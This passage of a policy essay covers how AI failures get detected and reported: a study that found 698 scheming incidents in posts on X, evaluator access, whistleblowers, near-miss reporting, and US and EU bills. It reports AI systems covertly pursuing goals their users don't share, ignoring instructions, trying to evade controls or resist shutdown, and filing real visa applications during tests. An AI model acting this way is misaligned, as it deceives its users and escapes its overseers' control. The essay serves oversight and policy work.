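Researchers can search public posts for AI failures that people have already noticed. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on the social network X that shared an exchange with an AI system as a screenshot or link. They looked for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They scored each case out of nine, kept those with at least five points and removed duplicates.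 From more than 183,420 transcripts, dated October 2025 to March 2026, they identified 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold.

That comparison makes it less likely that publicity alone explains the rise, but growth in the use of AI agents could still explain part of it. The count can't measure how often such behaviour occurs, because people post only what they notice and think worth sharing. Screenshots are also easier to fake than links to the original conversation. The study is more valuable for showing that the method works without help from the developers. Existing incident databases rely heavily on news reports and can take weeks or months to add a case, whereas posts are available almost at once. The method would not have found the lender's discrimination or a break-in during a private test, because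 no user saw either.

The study also bears on what developers should have known. If three researchers can find hundreds of incidents in public posts, a developer can hardly claim that it couldn't do the same.

Outside experts can examine a model more closely if its developer gives them access. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This access helps evaluators find weaknesses in the model itself, but if they have access only to the model, they can't tell that a filter is off on some other platform.

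Whistleblowers can report a failure only after someone has noticed it, so they are most useful when people inside a company know about a failure and nobody has reported it, as in Robodebt and apparently in the case of the German wiki. The Code treats protection from retaliation as one sign of a healthy company rather than a firm requirement. The experts who led its drafting recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers, and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

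Near misses could reveal a danger before it harms anyone, but developers dispute whether the law should require reports of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a paper from an association of leading developers, favours voluntary sharing. It warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that serious ones would be lost, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. Six of the Forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have piloted an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. These companies have an interest in whether reporting becomes mandatory, since they would have to file the reports. The risk of overload is still real, but a regulator could limit it by accepting monthly totals for minor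 events and requiring full reports only for the worst.

Pooling reports from many companies also makes rare faults easier to detect. Suppose a fault harms 1 patient in 100,000, and 50 hospitals each use the system on 20,000 patients a year. A single hospital would see one case every five years on average, but a regulator that received every report would see ten a year.

Regulators can also look for failures themselves. CISA scans federal agencies' systems from the internet, although many agencies had blocked the addresses it scans from, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). In the notice issued with BOD 26-04, CISA (2026) tells agencies to maintain its access. An AI authority could similarly test a lender from outside by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the postcode. It would need many pairs to find a bias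 as small as the one in the example, but it would not depend on the lender's willingness to look.

### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

American proposals mostly concern how fast companies report and who else inspects them. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, developers of certain models would have seven days after detecting an incident to report it to the Commerce Department, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов'язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The bill covers some events that may harm nobody, such as a model trying to evade controls or resist being shut down, and allows fines of up to $2 million.

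The White House wants reports sooner than that. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website during tests in May and August. The administration's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and appointed an official to design the reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. These practices may matter more than the demand for speed if they lead developers to watch their tests more closely.

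*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that would bring outsiders into AI companies or their testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations to verify models. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers would therefore benefit from finding and stopping a harmful agent early, whether or not they had to report the incident. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

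OpenAI itself asked Congress in September for mandatory rules that include incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Congress has not passed such a law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee, including one on incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

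In Brussels the discussion is about enforcing existing rules. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' declarations, because the most demanding obligations depend on them. A limit on detection time would require the same capacity, since a regulator that can't examine a company's records has to accept the date of discovery the company gives. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, developers may be unable to detect failures in the next generation of models as quickly as they can today, and any limit written into law would need regular revision.
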